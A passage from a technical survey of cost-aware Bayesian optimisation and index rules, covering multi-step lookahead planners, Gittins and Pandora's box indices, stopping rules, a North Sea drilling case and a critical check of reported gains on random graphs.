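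In 2021, *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* applied this method to an agent that seeks the best single result within a budget. Because the costs are unknown, the agent simulates a cost along with each result, and a branch gains no further reward once its simulated costs exceed the budget. The agent can therefore account for the benefit of testing a point whose cost is uncertain, since a low cost there would suggest that similar points have low costs too.

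The usual one-step rules can fail badly in this setting. Suppose the budget is 10, the best result so far is 0, and every option has a mean of 0. One option costs 10 and has a standard deviation of 10. Ten independent options cost 1 each and have a standard deviation of 1.1. The expected improvement per unit of cost is 0.40 for the expensive option and 0.44 for each cheap one. An agent that maximises this ratio tries a cheap option first, which leaves too little budget for the expensive one. Trying all ten cheap options improves the best result by about 1.7 on average, while the expensive option would have improved it by 4.0.

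Ignoring costs leads to the opposite mistake. If the expensive option had a standard deviation of 1.1 and the cheap ones 1.0, the rule with plain expected improvement would spend the whole budget on the expensive option for an average improvement of 0.44, while the ten cheap ones together would bring 1.5. The paper proves that for either rule and any number K, there is a problem in which the best policy's expected improvement is more than K times the rule's.

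The lookahead method has difficulty with large budgets. If the budget allows 50 evaluations but the tree covers only four, no branch exhausts the budget, so costs hardly affect the choice. The remedy is to simulate a simple cost-aware rule for as many steps as the tree covers and use the rule's total cost as a temporary budget. The tree search then looks for a better way to spend that amount.

The experiments compared two-step and four-step trees against expected improvement and two cost-adjusted versions of it. The eight problems included tuning machine-learning models and pushing an object with a robot. The four-step tree generally did best, and it beat the two-step tree on most problems. The trees took between 42 seconds and 7 minutes per decision, compared with 1 to 30 seconds for the simpler rules. The extra time is small in one of the problems, where a single evaluation takes between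 2 and 10 hours.

### Limits on movement

Lookahead matters even more when the agent's position limits where it can go next. For this problem, Folch and colleagues plan more than a hundred steps ahead. Their agent wants to identify the highest point of a function and keeps a set $\mathcal Z$ of points that could still be the maximum. A point remains in $\mathcal Z$ as long as its upper confidence bound is at least as high as the highest lower confidence bound anywhere. The agent plans its movements to minimise

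$$\max_{z,z'\in\mathcal Z}\operatorname{Var}\big[f(z)-f(z')\big],$$

the largest remaining uncertainty about the difference between two candidates.

This variance depends on which points the agent visits, but not on their order or on the readings. The planner therefore does not need to simulate readings or search a tree that grows exponentially. It chooses how often to visit each point, within the limits on movement, and takes only a few seconds per plan on discrete maps. After each real reading, the agent removes points from $\mathcal Z$ and plans again. Each plan accounts for how much the uncertainty will fall, but not for how different readings would lead to different routes.

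In one experiment, a boat searched a simulated lake with obstacles for the largest source of contamination. It took 50 readings per trip and had to end each trip at a port. By the second trip, the planner had identified the right place in about half of 25 runs and was more accurate than a version that planned with expected improvement. On standard test functions with limits on step size, a simpler method that searches only nearby often did just as well. None of these experiments measured the total reward collected on the way, which is what matters to the traveller.

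### Costs that depend on earlier actions

*Neural Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization in Dynamic Cost Settings* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, January 2026) introduced LookaHES, a planner that handles costs that depend on earlier actions, such as the distance from the last point or a discount for agents that have already travelled far. The agent must know the cost function in advance. The traveller's edge costs are both unknown and dependent on earlier actions, and Truong and colleagues know of no earlier work in Bayesian optimisation on such costs.

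LookaHES looks 20 steps ahead without building a huge tree. It draws a complete function from the posterior and reads off the values along the path, rather than simulating several readings at every step. With four readings per step, a 20-step tree would have about a trillion branches, while LookaHES used 64 sampled paths. It also replaces the separate decision variables with a neural network that proposes the next point from the history so far, so the number of quantities to optimise does not grow with the horizon.

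The formula that Truong and colleagues give for this simulation chooses the final point separately for each sampled function, as if the agent knew the whole function by then. Taken literally, the formula adds nothing to a plan's score for readings along the way, so only the cost of reaching the final point matters. For the score to reflect the value of learning, the final choice would have to depend only on the simulated readings.

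The experiments compared LookaHES with eight other methods on nine test functions, with three runs each. One was a one-shot tree, modified for the comparison to look 20 steps ahead as LookaHES does. The other seven were one-step or index rules, such as expected improvement and upper-confidence bounds. Each run was scored on its final point, from −1 for the worst possible value to 1 for the best.

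Under a strict limit on step size, the one-step rules often got stuck at a local peak. On the Ackley function, for example, expected improvement scored −0.55, while LookaHES scored 0.99 and the tree 0.96. Another test was to find the brightest area in a satellite image of night lights in Georgia and South Carolina. The two long-horizon planners scored 0.99 and 0.97 on it, and none of the one-step rules tested there scored above 0.54.

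LookaHES scored only 0.05 on the HolderTable function, while an upper-confidence rule with a large bonus reached 0.90. However, no single bonus worked well on every function. LookaHES was also sensitive to the kernel, as these average scores show.

| Function | Tree, squared-exponential | LookaHES, squared-exponential | Tree, Matérn 0.5 | LookaHES, Matérn 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.88 | −0.10 |
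| Alpine | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Draw from a Gaussian process | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 | −0.04 |

Truong and colleagues conclude that the kernel does not matter as long as the model fits the function well. But the tree used the same kernels and did well with both, so a poor fit cannot fully explain LookaHES's low scores. More likely, the network failed to learn a good plan from the rougher sampled functions.

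A horizon longer than five steps was needed only for the function drawn from a Gaussian process. On Ackley and Alpine, both planners scored at least 0.98 with a horizon of five. On the Gaussian process function, LookaHES scored 0.45 with horizons of 5, 10 and 15 and 0.81 with 20, while the tree scored 0.99 with 15 and 0.92 with 20. With only five starting readings instead of 25, both planners scored about 0.45 on this function even with a horizon of 20, because the model was too poor to show where the peak was.

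A protein-design test shows more clearly when a long horizon is necessary. The agent tried to make a protein more fluorescent by changing one amino acid at a time, at 12 positions with two choices each. Truong and colleagues fitted a model to real fluorescence data and added an artificial term that depends on the number of edits. This term peaks at about 1.5 after two edits, drops below zero after six or seven, and rises to about 2.3 after eleven or twelve. From the first peak, the agent needs about eight more edits before the term exceeds 1.5 again.

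The one-step rules stayed near the first peak, with a fluorescence of about 1.5. LookaHES looked 12 steps ahead, used a language model to propose the edits, and reached about 2.7. This shows that the method can cross a long valley, but not how often real proteins require such planning, because the designers put the valley there.

Simple rules can still outperform lookahead when movement is costly but not restricted. On a 50-dimensional version of Ackley with a cost proportional to distance, always choosing the point with the highest posterior mean scored 0.84, compared with 0.71 for LookaHES and 0.43 for the tree. When step size was strictly limited, the same rule scored only −0.27, while LookaHES scored 0.74 and the tree 0.81.

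## Index rules and clairvoyant bounds

Lookahead is hard partly because a reading on one option can change the estimates for all the others. When the options are independent, the agent can sometimes find the exact best policy with an index rule. Under such a rule, the agent computes a number for each option from that option alone and picks the option with the highest number.

### The Gittins index

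As Brown and Smith recount, Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that an index rule is optimal for bandit problems with independent options. The proof assumes that an option changes only when the agent plays it, and that the discount factor $\delta<1$ is the same in every round. An option's index is defined by a problem in which the agent has only that option and can retire at any time for a lump sum $M$. The Gittins index is the value of $M$ at which continuing to play and retiring immediately are equally good.

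Suppose the company in the opening drilling example can drill as many wells as it likes, one per period, with $\delta=0.9$. Every well in field A brings 10, so drilling there for ever is worth $10/(1-0.9)=100$, which is the field's index. In field B, the first well shows whether every well brings 15 or 3. If it brings 15, the company keeps drilling there, for a total of 150. If it brings 3, the company retires in the next period. The index of B therefore solves

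$$M=\tfrac12\times150+\tfrac12\,(3+0.9M),$$

which gives $M\approx139$, the same as a guaranteed 13.9 per well. The company should start in B, although it expects only 9 from the first well.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the general idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The agent can make each comparison separately, so the computation grows with the number of options rather than the number of combinations of their states.

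Guha and Munagala (2008), in *Sequential Design of Experiments via Linear Programming*, point out that the Gittins index is no longer optimal if the agent has a fixed number of equally weighted rounds, or if only its final choice earns a reward. They also cite a proof that no index exists when switching between options has a cost. Every move in the traveller's problem has a cost, so scoring each node separately would not in general give the best walk, even if all the rewards were independent.

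### Pandora's box

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved a problem in which only the best result counts. An agent faces several closed boxes with independent contents. Opening a box costs $c$ and reveals its value $v$, whose distribution the agent knows beforehand. The agent can stop at any time and keep the best value it has found. The index of a box is the number $g$ that solves

$$\mathbb E[\max(v-g,\,0)]=c.$$

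The left-hand side is the expected improvement over $g$, so $g$ is the value in hand at which the agent is indifferent to opening the box. Weitzman proved that the agent should open the unopened box with the highest index, and stop once the best value found so far is at least as high as every remaining index.

Suppose two boxes each cost 1 to open and have normally distributed values. The risky box has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, which gives an index of about 11.4. The safe box has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives an index of about 10.1. The agent should therefore open the risky box first, despite its lower mean. It stops if it finds at least 10.1, which happens 49 per cent of the time, and otherwise opens the safe box too. This policy earns 10.60 on average after costs.

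Opening the safe box first, then the risky one if the safe box contains less than 11.4, earns only 10.27. If the agent opens the risky box first, a bad result does little harm because the agent can still open the safe box, and a good result saves the cost of doing so. If the agent could keep the contents of both boxes, as the traveller keeps every reward, it would open both and the order would not matter.

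A rule that looks only one step ahead can open boxes in the wrong order. In an example from Scully and Terenin, the agent already has 10 and can open two more boxes for 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability one half, the second contains 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. After costs, the expected improvement is 1 for the first box and 0.6 for the second, so a one-step rule starts with the first and earns 11.3 on average. The indices are 12 and 13, so the optimal rule starts with the second and earns 11.4. Starting with the second box costs 0.3 more on average, because the agent opens both boxes more often, but the final prize is worth 0.4 more on average.

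### Why the proof needs independence

One way to prove Weitzman's result is to change how the agent pays. The cost $c$ equals the average amount by which $v$ exceeds $g$. Suppose that opening a box is free, but an agent who keeps a box worth more than $g$ has to hand over the excess. This is never worse for the agent on average than paying $c$, since it hands over nothing for boxes it does not keep. A box it keeps is now worth $\min(v,g)$, so if the agent starts with $b$, no policy can earn more than

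$$\mathbb E\Big[\max\big\{b,\;\max_i \min(v_i,g_i)\big\}\Big].$$

An agent following the index rule earns exactly this amount. It always opens the remaining box with the highest index, so if the value inside exceeds that index, it also exceeds the index of every other unopened box, and the agent stops and keeps the box. The agent therefore hands over every excess, and the two ways of paying have the same expected cost. In the example from Scully and Terenin, the formula gives $0.2\times13+0.4\times12+0.4\times10=11.4$.

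*The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves the same formula for boxes that the agent opens in stages, using extended definitions of the index and the capped value. For example, a box could be a machine-learning model whose training the agent can pause at checkpoints. The readings from one model may depend on each other in any way, as long as they carry no information about the other models.

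The argument fails when boxes are correlated. It requires the cost of opening a box to equal the average excess when the agent opens it, whatever the agent has found in other boxes, but each discovery changes that average. The index also leaves out what opening a box would reveal about the others.

For example, let the agent already have 10. Box Y contains 20 or nothing, with equal probability, and costs 4 to open, so its index is 12. Box X contains 5 or nothing, also with equal probability, and costs 1, so its index is 3. If the boxes are independent, the agent should open only Y, which earns 11 on average. Now suppose X contains 5 exactly when Y contains 20. The agent should open X first and go on to Y only if X is full, which earns

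$$-1+\tfrac12(20-4)+\tfrac12\times10=12.$$

Each box has the same cost and distribution in both cases, so no rule that evaluates each box separately can be right in both. Vu and colleagues prove this limit for index rules in general.

### The index with Gaussian process beliefs

Xie and colleagues nevertheless use the Pandora's box index as a heuristic for correlated options. After each reading, the agent updates its Gaussian process in the usual way, then recalculates the index of every point $x$ from the new posterior mean and variance by solving

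$$\mathbb E\big[\max(f(x)-g,\,0)\big]=\lambda\,c(x).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ converts costs into the units of the reward, or adjusts the rule to a budget. The agent uses correlations to learn from past readings but ignores correlations when it values the next reading. The rule takes little more computation than expected improvement.

The index amounts to an upper-confidence score whose bonus depends on the cost. It is 0.9 posterior standard deviations above the mean if the scaled cost is a tenth of the standard deviation, and 3.4 above if the scaled cost is a ten-thousandth. If the cost equals the standard deviation, as for the safe box, the index is 0.9 standard deviations below the mean. Exploration therefore declines as costs rise, whereas dividing expected improvement by cost gives the same choice even if every cost becomes a thousand times larger.

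The index also avoids the mistake described earlier, in which an agent with a budget of 10 preferred ten cheap options to one expensive option that was better than all of them together. With $\lambda=0.1$, the expensive option has an index of about 9.0 and each cheap one about 1.0. Xie and colleagues tested a continuous problem of this type, and the index rule did much better than expected improvement per unit of cost.

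The other experiments gave mixed results. On functions drawn from the agent's own prior, the index rule did at least as well as a multi-step lookahead planner in 8 dimensions and clearly better in 16, though versions of expected improvement usually did about as well as the index rule. In 32 dimensions with equal costs, no method beat random search. On three standard test functions in 16 dimensions, the rule did well on Ackley, which has many local peaks, but most other methods beat it on Rosenbrock, which has few, when costs were equal.

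The rule also matched or beat the alternatives on a pest-control problem with 25 variables and a simulated lunar landing with 12, but did poorly at tuning a robot that pushes objects. A version that halves $\lambda$ whenever the index indicates stopping was more reliable on Rosenbrock and the robot problem. Xie and colleagues expect the index to work best when the main decision is between distant points, because distant points are nearly uncorrelated. Such decisions are common in high dimensions. There is less reason to expect the index to work well on a small graph whose nodes resemble one another.

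Vu and colleagues bound the loss from recalculating the index. Suppose that, in every situation that could arise, one more reading changes the standalone values of the other options by at most $\bar\varepsilon$ in total, on average. With at most $H$ readings left, the rule then earns at most $2H\bar\varepsilon$ less than the best policy. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and 20 readings remain, the loss is at most 4. The bound is useful only when options share little information, and Vu and colleagues do not show that its conditions hold for correlated Gaussian processes in general.

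### When to stop evaluating

In their later paper, *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie and colleagues also apply Weitzman's stopping rule to correlated options. The agent stops when no point's index exceeds the best result so far, or equivalently, when no point's expected improvement is worth its cost. They prove that if the agent chooses points by either the index or expected improvement per unit of cost, this rule does at least as well on average as stopping after the first evaluation. With either method of choosing, each evaluation before stopping has an expected improvement of at least its cost.

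This also limits how much the agent spends. Let $U$ be the difference between the expected maximum of the function and the prior mean at the first point, and let $C$ be the cost of the first evaluation. The expected total cost is at most $U+C$. To stay within an average budget $B$, the agent can set $\lambda=U/(B-C)$. For example, if $U=2$, $C=1$ and $B=11$, then $\lambda=0.2$.

The rule is guaranteed to do no worse than stopping immediately, but it can still stop too soon. In the example with correlated boxes, suppose Y costs 5.5 instead of 4. Its index then falls to 9, so an agent who already has 10 stops at once. But opening X first, and then Y only if X is full, would earn 11.25.

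On eight-dimensional functions drawn from the agent's prior, the rule came close to the best stopping times chosen in hindsight. Xie and colleagues also compared seven stopping rules for tuning neural networks on 35 datasets. When the agent chose points by the index, their rule ranked in the top three on 21 to 26 datasets, depending on how heavily costs counted. In a search over network sizes for three image datasets, it was competitive on one. On the other two, it did worse than simple rules that stop when recent evaluations have brought little or no improvement.

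### Drilling in the North Sea

Another way to use indices with correlated options is to group the options that depend on one another most. Brown and Smith tried this on a model of an oil and gas field off Norway, which Martinelli and colleagues had built with experts from the oil company Statoil. The model represents beliefs with a discrete Bayesian network, not a Gaussian process. The network starts with four "kitchens", places where heat may have turned organic material into oil or gas. The oil or gas may then have migrated to 13 "prospects", underground structures that could have trapped it. The company can drill at 25 targets, each belonging to one prospect.

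A target can contain oil, contain gas or be dry, and a find at one target proves that its prospect contains oil or gas. Each of the 25 targets is either undrilled or has one of three known results, so there are $4^{25}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible states, which is far too many to solve the Bellman recursion.

Brown and Smith divide the targets into clusters and treat the clusters as independent. Within a cluster, the company accounts fully for what each well would reveal about the others. Gittins's theorem still does not quite apply, because the best target to drill next in a cluster can depend on what the company could do elsewhere. In one cluster, target 9A is a poor prospect in itself but cheap and informative, and the company should drill it first if it could retire for less than 9.5 billion dollars. If it could retire for 43 to 66 billion, it should start with 5C, the target with the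 highest expected value. In that case it would drill only the best targets before retiring, so information about the rest would be of little use.

Brown and Smith obtain an index for each cluster by fixing the drilling order that would be best if that cluster were the only one. The company works on the cluster with the highest index and quits when no index is positive. In most versions, it updates its beliefs about every cluster after each well. With the largest clusters, it updates its beliefs only within the cluster it is drilling, because updating them all would have taken too long.

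They simulated 400 possible fields for each of two cases. In one, every kitchen was certain to have produced gas. In the other, each kitchen had a 40 per cent chance of having produced gas, a 40 per cent chance of oil and a 20 per cent chance of neither. The table gives average values in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Sources certain | Sources uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 20,217 | 12,272 |
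| Myopic | 22,714 | 16,915 |
| One-step lookahead | 22,239 | 16,891 |
| Index rule, 13 clusters | 22,991 | 17,409 |
| Index rule, 6 clusters | 23,148 | 17,688 |
| Index rule, 4 large clusters | 23,150 | 17,717 |
| Upper bound on any policy | 23,248 | 17,894 |

The naive rule ranks the targets by their initial expected values and never updates the ranking. The myopic rule updates it after every well, which adds about 2,500 in one case and 4,600 in the other. The index rule with large clusters also plans for what wells will reveal, which adds a further 436 and 802. So most of the benefit of learning in this field comes from reacting to results, and less comes from choosing wells for their information.

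One-step lookahead did significantly worse than the myopic rule when the sources were certain, and about equally well when they were uncertain. The lookahead rule assumes that the company will learn from the next well and then drill the remaining targets in a fixed order. With only one chance to learn, information from the first well seems very valuable, so the rule starts with target 9B, which is informative but has an expected value of only 319 million dollars when the sources are certain. The rule makes the same assumption again after that well, and so keeps putting off the most profitable wells. The index rules start with 10B, which has an expected value of 5,698 million dollars, because the company can drill the best target now and learn later.

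### Upper bounds from partial clairvoyance

Brown and Smith needed an upper bound to know that their index rule was nearly optimal. The average earnings of a clairvoyant who knows everything provide one, but it is often loose. In the opening example with two wells, the clairvoyant would drill twice in B if it brings 15 and twice in A otherwise, earning 25 on average, while the best policy without this knowledge earns 21.5.

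Brown and Smith use a weaker form of clairvoyance, in which the company plans each cluster knowing the results in every cluster except that one. They compare it to blind man's bluff, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. In each simulated field, they calculate the probabilities for each cluster given the results in all the others, find an upper limit on what the company could earn with this knowledge, and average these limits over the fields. The company could always ignore the extra information and follow the best real policy, so no real policy has a higher expected value than this average.

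The limit for each field comes from a formula based on work by Peter Whittle. Let $\phi_i(m)$ be the value of cluster $i$ alone when the company can retire at any time for $m$, and let $B$ be large enough that it would retire at once. The limit is

$$B-\int_0^B\prod_i\phi_i'(m)\,dm.$$

The derivative $\phi_i'(m)$ is the average discount on the retirement sum, which the company receives only when it has finished with the cluster. If the choices within each cluster did not depend on the other clusters, the total wait would be the sum of the separate waits, so the discounts would multiply and the formula would be exact. When the choices do depend on other clusters, the formula can be too high but never too low. Brown and Smith found that the error was at most 0.3 per cent in their examples.

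Larger clusters give tighter bounds, since the company gains less from knowing the results in other clusters. With certain sources, the bound falls from 25,244 with 25 single-target clusters to 23,248 with four large ones. The best index rule is therefore within 0.4 per cent of optimal in that case, and within 1.0 per cent when the sources are uncertain. The tighter bounds took more than 30 hours to compute in each case, while simulating the index rule took about seven minutes.

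The same calculations show which clusters to merge. Knowing all the other results raised the value of prospect 7 by $451 million and of prospect 11 by $603 million. After Brown and Smith merged these two with prospects 8 and 12, knowing the results outside the combined cluster raised its value by only $2 million.

Bounds can also rule out individual choices. With certain sources, no policy that starts at 9B can average more than 22,975. The index rule earns 23,150, so 9B cannot be the best first well. Apart from 10B, only 13B has a bound above 23,150, and the difference is just 2 million.

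Applying the method to the traveller would not be straightforward. Brown and Smith's clusters work because most of the dependence lies within small groups of targets with only a few possible results each. A Gaussian process with a long length scale has no natural groups, and its readings are continuous, so a cluster has infinitely many states. The rig, unlike the traveller, also has no travel costs.

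### Guarantees when testing has a fixed budget

Suppose an agent can run $T$ tests on $n$ independent options and must then choose one. Only the final choice earns a reward, as when a firm tests several products before launching one. The problem is NP-hard if tests of different options have different costs, and nobody knows an efficient exact method even when all tests cost the same. Guha and Munagala gave the first efficient algorithm with a constant-factor guarantee, achieving at least a quarter of the best policy's expected value. They guaranteed at least half for an agent who subtracts testing costs from its reward.

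Later work raised the guarantee for a fixed budget to one third. Guha (2026), in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*, shows that the algorithm behind this result can really do that badly, and gives another that always achieves at least $(1-e^{-2})/2$, or about 0.43. It starts from an easier problem in which the limits apply only on average:

$$\max\sum_iR_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\Big(q_i+\frac{w_i}{T}\Big)\le2.$$

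For each option $i$, the agent needs a plan for when to continue testing, select the option or reject it. Under this plan, $q_i$ is the probability of selecting the option, $w_i$ is the average number of tests, and $R_i$ is the average payoff. Any real policy selects at most one option and uses at most $T$ tests, so it satisfies the constraint. The solution is therefore an upper bound on what any real policy can earn. A computer can find this bound efficiently because the plans interact only through the one sum.

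The agent then carries out the plans one after another, starting with those that have the highest payoff per unit of the constraint. It stops when a plan selects an option. If it runs out of tests partway through a plan, it takes the option it is testing. In the worst case, the chance that the agent is still searching falls as $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is how much of the total of 2 the earlier plans account for. Averaging over the whole range gives the factor:

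$$\tfrac12\int_0^2e^{-x}\,dx=\frac{1-e^{-2}}2\approx0.43.$$

A more elaborate version approaches $1-1/e$, or about 0.63, in what Guha calls the non-vanishing regime, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $T\cdot L$ is much larger than $\log(n/L)$. Here $L$ is an upper bound on the best policy's value, calculated with separate limits on selections and tests.

However, the guarantee improves very slowly as the number of tests grows. With 1,000 options and $L=0.5$, the formulas give a guarantee above 0.43 only after tens of millions of tests. If one test reveals an option's value completely, 1,000 tests are enough to guarantee about 0.56.

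These factors compare the agent with the best policy under the same budget, and even that policy may earn far less than a clairvoyant. Suppose there are $n$ options and $n/2$ tests, each option is worth 1 with probability $1/n$ and otherwise nothing, and testing an option reveals its value. For large $n$, a clairvoyant earns about 0.63 on average, while the best policy earns about 0.39.

Guha also uses upper bounds to decide when more testing is pointless, including when the agent can switch between options only a limited number of times. In one example, the agent has a known option worth 0.6 and 10,000 untested ones, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being worth 1. It has 1,000 tests left but can switch only ten times. Full knowledge of the options would be worth about 0.4, but with ten switches the agent can gain at most 0.004, so it may as well stop. A similar bound applies when the agent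 must travel between options within a limited total distance. All these guarantees require the options to be independent, so they don't cover a traveller who uses the reward at one node to predict the reward at another.

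## How the rules compare on graphs

None of the guarantees for index rules or upper-confidence rules applies to the traveller's problem, so the evidence for its heuristics comes mostly from simulations. Besides the five-node map, Caballero and colleagues tested four rules on the drone problem and on 270 random graphs.

### The drone in the compound

The drone starts outside, at node 31, and can enter the three buildings through windows at nodes 8 (northwest), 11 (northeast) and 22 (south). The police assume that rooms with more connections hold more information and that longer flights carry more risk of detection. They plan to make a noise before the drone breaks a window, so a window is no riskier than any other crossing. The drone's prior means equal the true average reward and cost. The table gives one walk for each setting, where $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are the weights on the bonuses for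 uncertainty.

| Rule | Walk | New nodes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 31-11-8-7-6-9-10 | 6 | 126.66 |
| Upper-confidence, $\lambda=1$ | 31-11-8-7-6-9-10 | 6 | 126.66 |
| Upper-confidence, $\lambda=10$ | 31-11-8-22-26-27-28-23 | 7 | 161.73 |
| H-path, $H=3$, $\alpha=0$ or 1 | 31-11-22-8 | 3 | 129.15 |
| H-path, $H=3$, $\alpha=10$ | 31-11-22-8-11 | 3 | 89.15 |
| H-path, $H=4$, any $\alpha$ | 31-11-31-8-22 | 3 | 135.83 |
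| H-path, $H=5$, any $\alpha$ | 31-11-22-11-12 | 3 | 42.40 |
| Certainty-equivalent, 1 restart | 31-11-8-22-26-27-28-29-30 | 8 | 173.29 |
| Certainty-equivalent, 10 restarts | 31-22-23-28-27-26-22-11-8-7 | 8 | 152.60 |
| Certainty-equivalent, 100 restarts | 31-22-23-28-27-26-25-24-21-22-11-8-7 | 11 | 207.88 |

Most of the difference between the rules came from the south building, where large rewards are relatively common. The myopic drone went into the northwest building and stopped there, as did the upper-confidence drone with $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=10$, the upper-confidence drone flew from window 8 to window 22 and explored four rooms in the south building, which raised its net gain by 28 per cent.

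The best walk explores the south building in a loop. The certainty-equivalent drone took the same route as far as room 26 with 10 restarts and with 100. It then went straight back to the window at node 22 with 10 restarts, but with 100 it went back through rooms 25, 24 and 21, a detour that added 55.28.

The H-path drone never reached more than three new nodes. Caballero and colleagues conclude that looking too far ahead made its performance worse, but the walks suggest that its neighbourhood search was also at fault. With $H=4$, the drone stopped at node 22, although 22-26-27-28-29 was an allowed path of four moves. The certainty-equivalent drone with one restart had seen the same three rewards when it reached node 22, and it went that way, so the H-path drone's search probably missed this path.

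Long flights between buildings explain the two worst results. With $H=3$ and $\alpha=10$, the drone's last move was to fly from node 8 back to node 11, which it had already visited. That move had a cost of 40, which is the whole difference between 129.15 and 89.15. The drone had not flown this edge before, so it probably chose the edge for the uncertainty bonus.

With $H=5$, the drone flew from node 11 to node 22 and straight back. The totals for $H=3$ and $H=4$ imply that flying from 11 to 22 costs 6.68 more than flying from 11 to 8 via 31. If costs equal distances, as they do on the five-node map, the route via 31 costs at least as much as the direct flight from 11 to 8, which costs 40. The round trip to node 22 would then have cost at least 93.

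One map and one run per setting are too few to rank the rules. The choice of setting changed the H-path drone's net gain by 93 and the certainty-equivalent drone's by 55, which is more than the difference between many of the rules.

### Random graphs

For the larger experiment, Caballero and colleagues used Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of being joined by an edge, here called the density. They placed 20, 50 or 80 nodes at random in a 10-by-10 square, used densities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and generated 30 connected graphs for each of the nine combinations. The table shows the average percentage improvement over the myopic policy. The reported 95 per cent confidence intervals range from ±0.12 to ±2.48 percentage points.

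| Nodes | Density | Upper-confidence | H-path | Certainty-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 33.1 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 23.5 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 31.3 | 70.2 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 40.5 | 29.4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| 50 | 0.8 | −17.4 | 27.2 | 38.6 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 27.3 | 53.4 | 22.9 |
| 80 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 26.6 | 32.5 |
| 80 | 0.8 | −5.3 | 19.4 | 99.6 |

Both planning rules beat the myopic policy in every row. The upper-confidence rule did worse than the myopic policy in three rows, all with at least 50 nodes and a density of at least 0.5. In those rows the traveller would have done better with no bonus, since $\lambda=0$ gives the myopic policy.

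Certainty-equivalent planning has a higher average improvement than the H-path policy in six of the nine rows, although the two are nearly equal with 50 nodes and a density of 0.5. Over all nine rows, the average improvement is about 42 per cent for certainty-equivalent planning and 30 per cent for H-path. This lead comes entirely from the two rows where certainty-equivalent planning gains 70.2 and 99.6 per cent. Without those rows, its average is 29 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for H-path.

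### Are gains of 70 to 100 per cent possible?

These two gains are too large for the experiment as Caballero and colleagues describe it. The rewards on the five-node map all fit the formula

$$d+a+da+d^2+a^2,$$

where $d$ is a node's number of connections and $a$ is the average number its neighbours have. Caballero and colleagues use the same reward function on the random graphs, where nodes can have far more connections. With 80 nodes and a density of 0.8, both $d$ and $a$ are about 64, so a typical node pays about 12,500. No edge can cost more than 14.2, because costs are distances within the square. Net gain is therefore almost proportional to the number of nodes the traveller visits.

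On such a map, the myopic traveller should keep moving to new nodes until it has visited every neighbour of its current node. A node has about 63 neighbours on average, out of 79 other nodes. If the traveller stops at a typical node, it has collected at least 63 rewards, and a clairvoyant who collects all 79 earns only about 25 per cent more. Certainty-equivalent planning reportedly earned 99.6 per cent more than the myopic traveller. With 20 nodes at the same density, the limit is again about 25 per cent, but the reported gain is 70.2 per cent. The limit is somewhat higher if the traveller stops at a poorly connected node, but not high enough to explain these averages.

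The myopic traveller should usually come much closer to visiting every node. Tishby, Biham and Katzav (2016), in *The distribution of path lengths of self avoiding walks on Erdős-Rényi networks*, studied a walker that moves to a random unvisited neighbour until there are none left. On a graph with $N$ nodes and an average of $c$ neighbours per node, a typical walk has about

$$N\left[1-\frac{1}{c}\ln\!\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)\right]$$

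steps if $c$ is large enough. The table compares the reported gains with the most that a clairvoyant could add to such a walk if every node paid the same and movement were free.

| Nodes | Density | Share of nodes reached | Most a clairvoyant could add | Largest reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 92% | 9% | 24% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 98% | 2% | 70% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 83% | 20% | 41% |
| 80 | 0.2 | 90% | 11% | 53% |
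| 80 | 0.8 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 100% |

The comparison is rough, because the myopic traveller does not move at random. It learns that well-connected nodes give higher rewards, so it tends to leave poorly connected ones until last, when they are harder to reach. This could explain some of the excess on the sparser graphs. On the sparsest graphs, with 20 nodes and a density of 0.2, the random walker typically gets stuck after visiting about half the nodes, so a gain of 33 per cent there is plausible.

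Other figures in the experiment are also hard to explain. With 50 nodes and a density of 0.8, the upper-confidence traveller earned 17 per cent less than the myopic one at $\lambda=1$. If the signal variance is 1, the upper-confidence traveller's bonus is at most 2, while a typical node's reward is nearly 5,000, so the bonus should rarely change the traveller's choice.

The confidence intervals are also surprisingly narrow. With 20 nodes and a density of 0.2, the interval for certainty-equivalent planning is ±0.13. For 30 graphs, this implies that the improvement had a standard deviation across graphs of only about 0.35 percentage points. But missing one more node on a 20-node graph changes the total by around 5 per cent.

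The program may have differed from the description, or rounding errors may have distorted the estimates. The noise-free update inverts the matrix $K$, which is nearly singular when many nodes have similar features. A small rounding error can then make a valuable node look worthless, so a myopic traveller might stop early. Readers could check for this using the total earnings and the number of nodes visited, but Caballero and colleagues report only percentages for this experiment.

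### Tuning, beliefs and baselines

Even if the figures are correct, they favour rules with more settings to choose from. For each row, Caballero and colleagues report each rule's best setting on the same 30 graphs. They tried nine combinations of $H$ and $\alpha$, three numbers of restarts and two positive values of $\lambda$. If a rule's settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best of nine would appear about 1.5 standard errors better than it really was, the best of three about 0.8 and the best of two about 0.6.

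The best number of restarts was 1 in two rows, 10 in three and 100 in four, with no clear pattern, so a traveller on a new graph would not know which number to use. The rules also need very different amounts of computation. With 80 nodes and a density of 0.8, one run of the label-setting heuristic checks about 400,000 moves. A single decision with 100 restarts therefore requires about 40 million checks, while the myopic policy compares about 63 neighbours.

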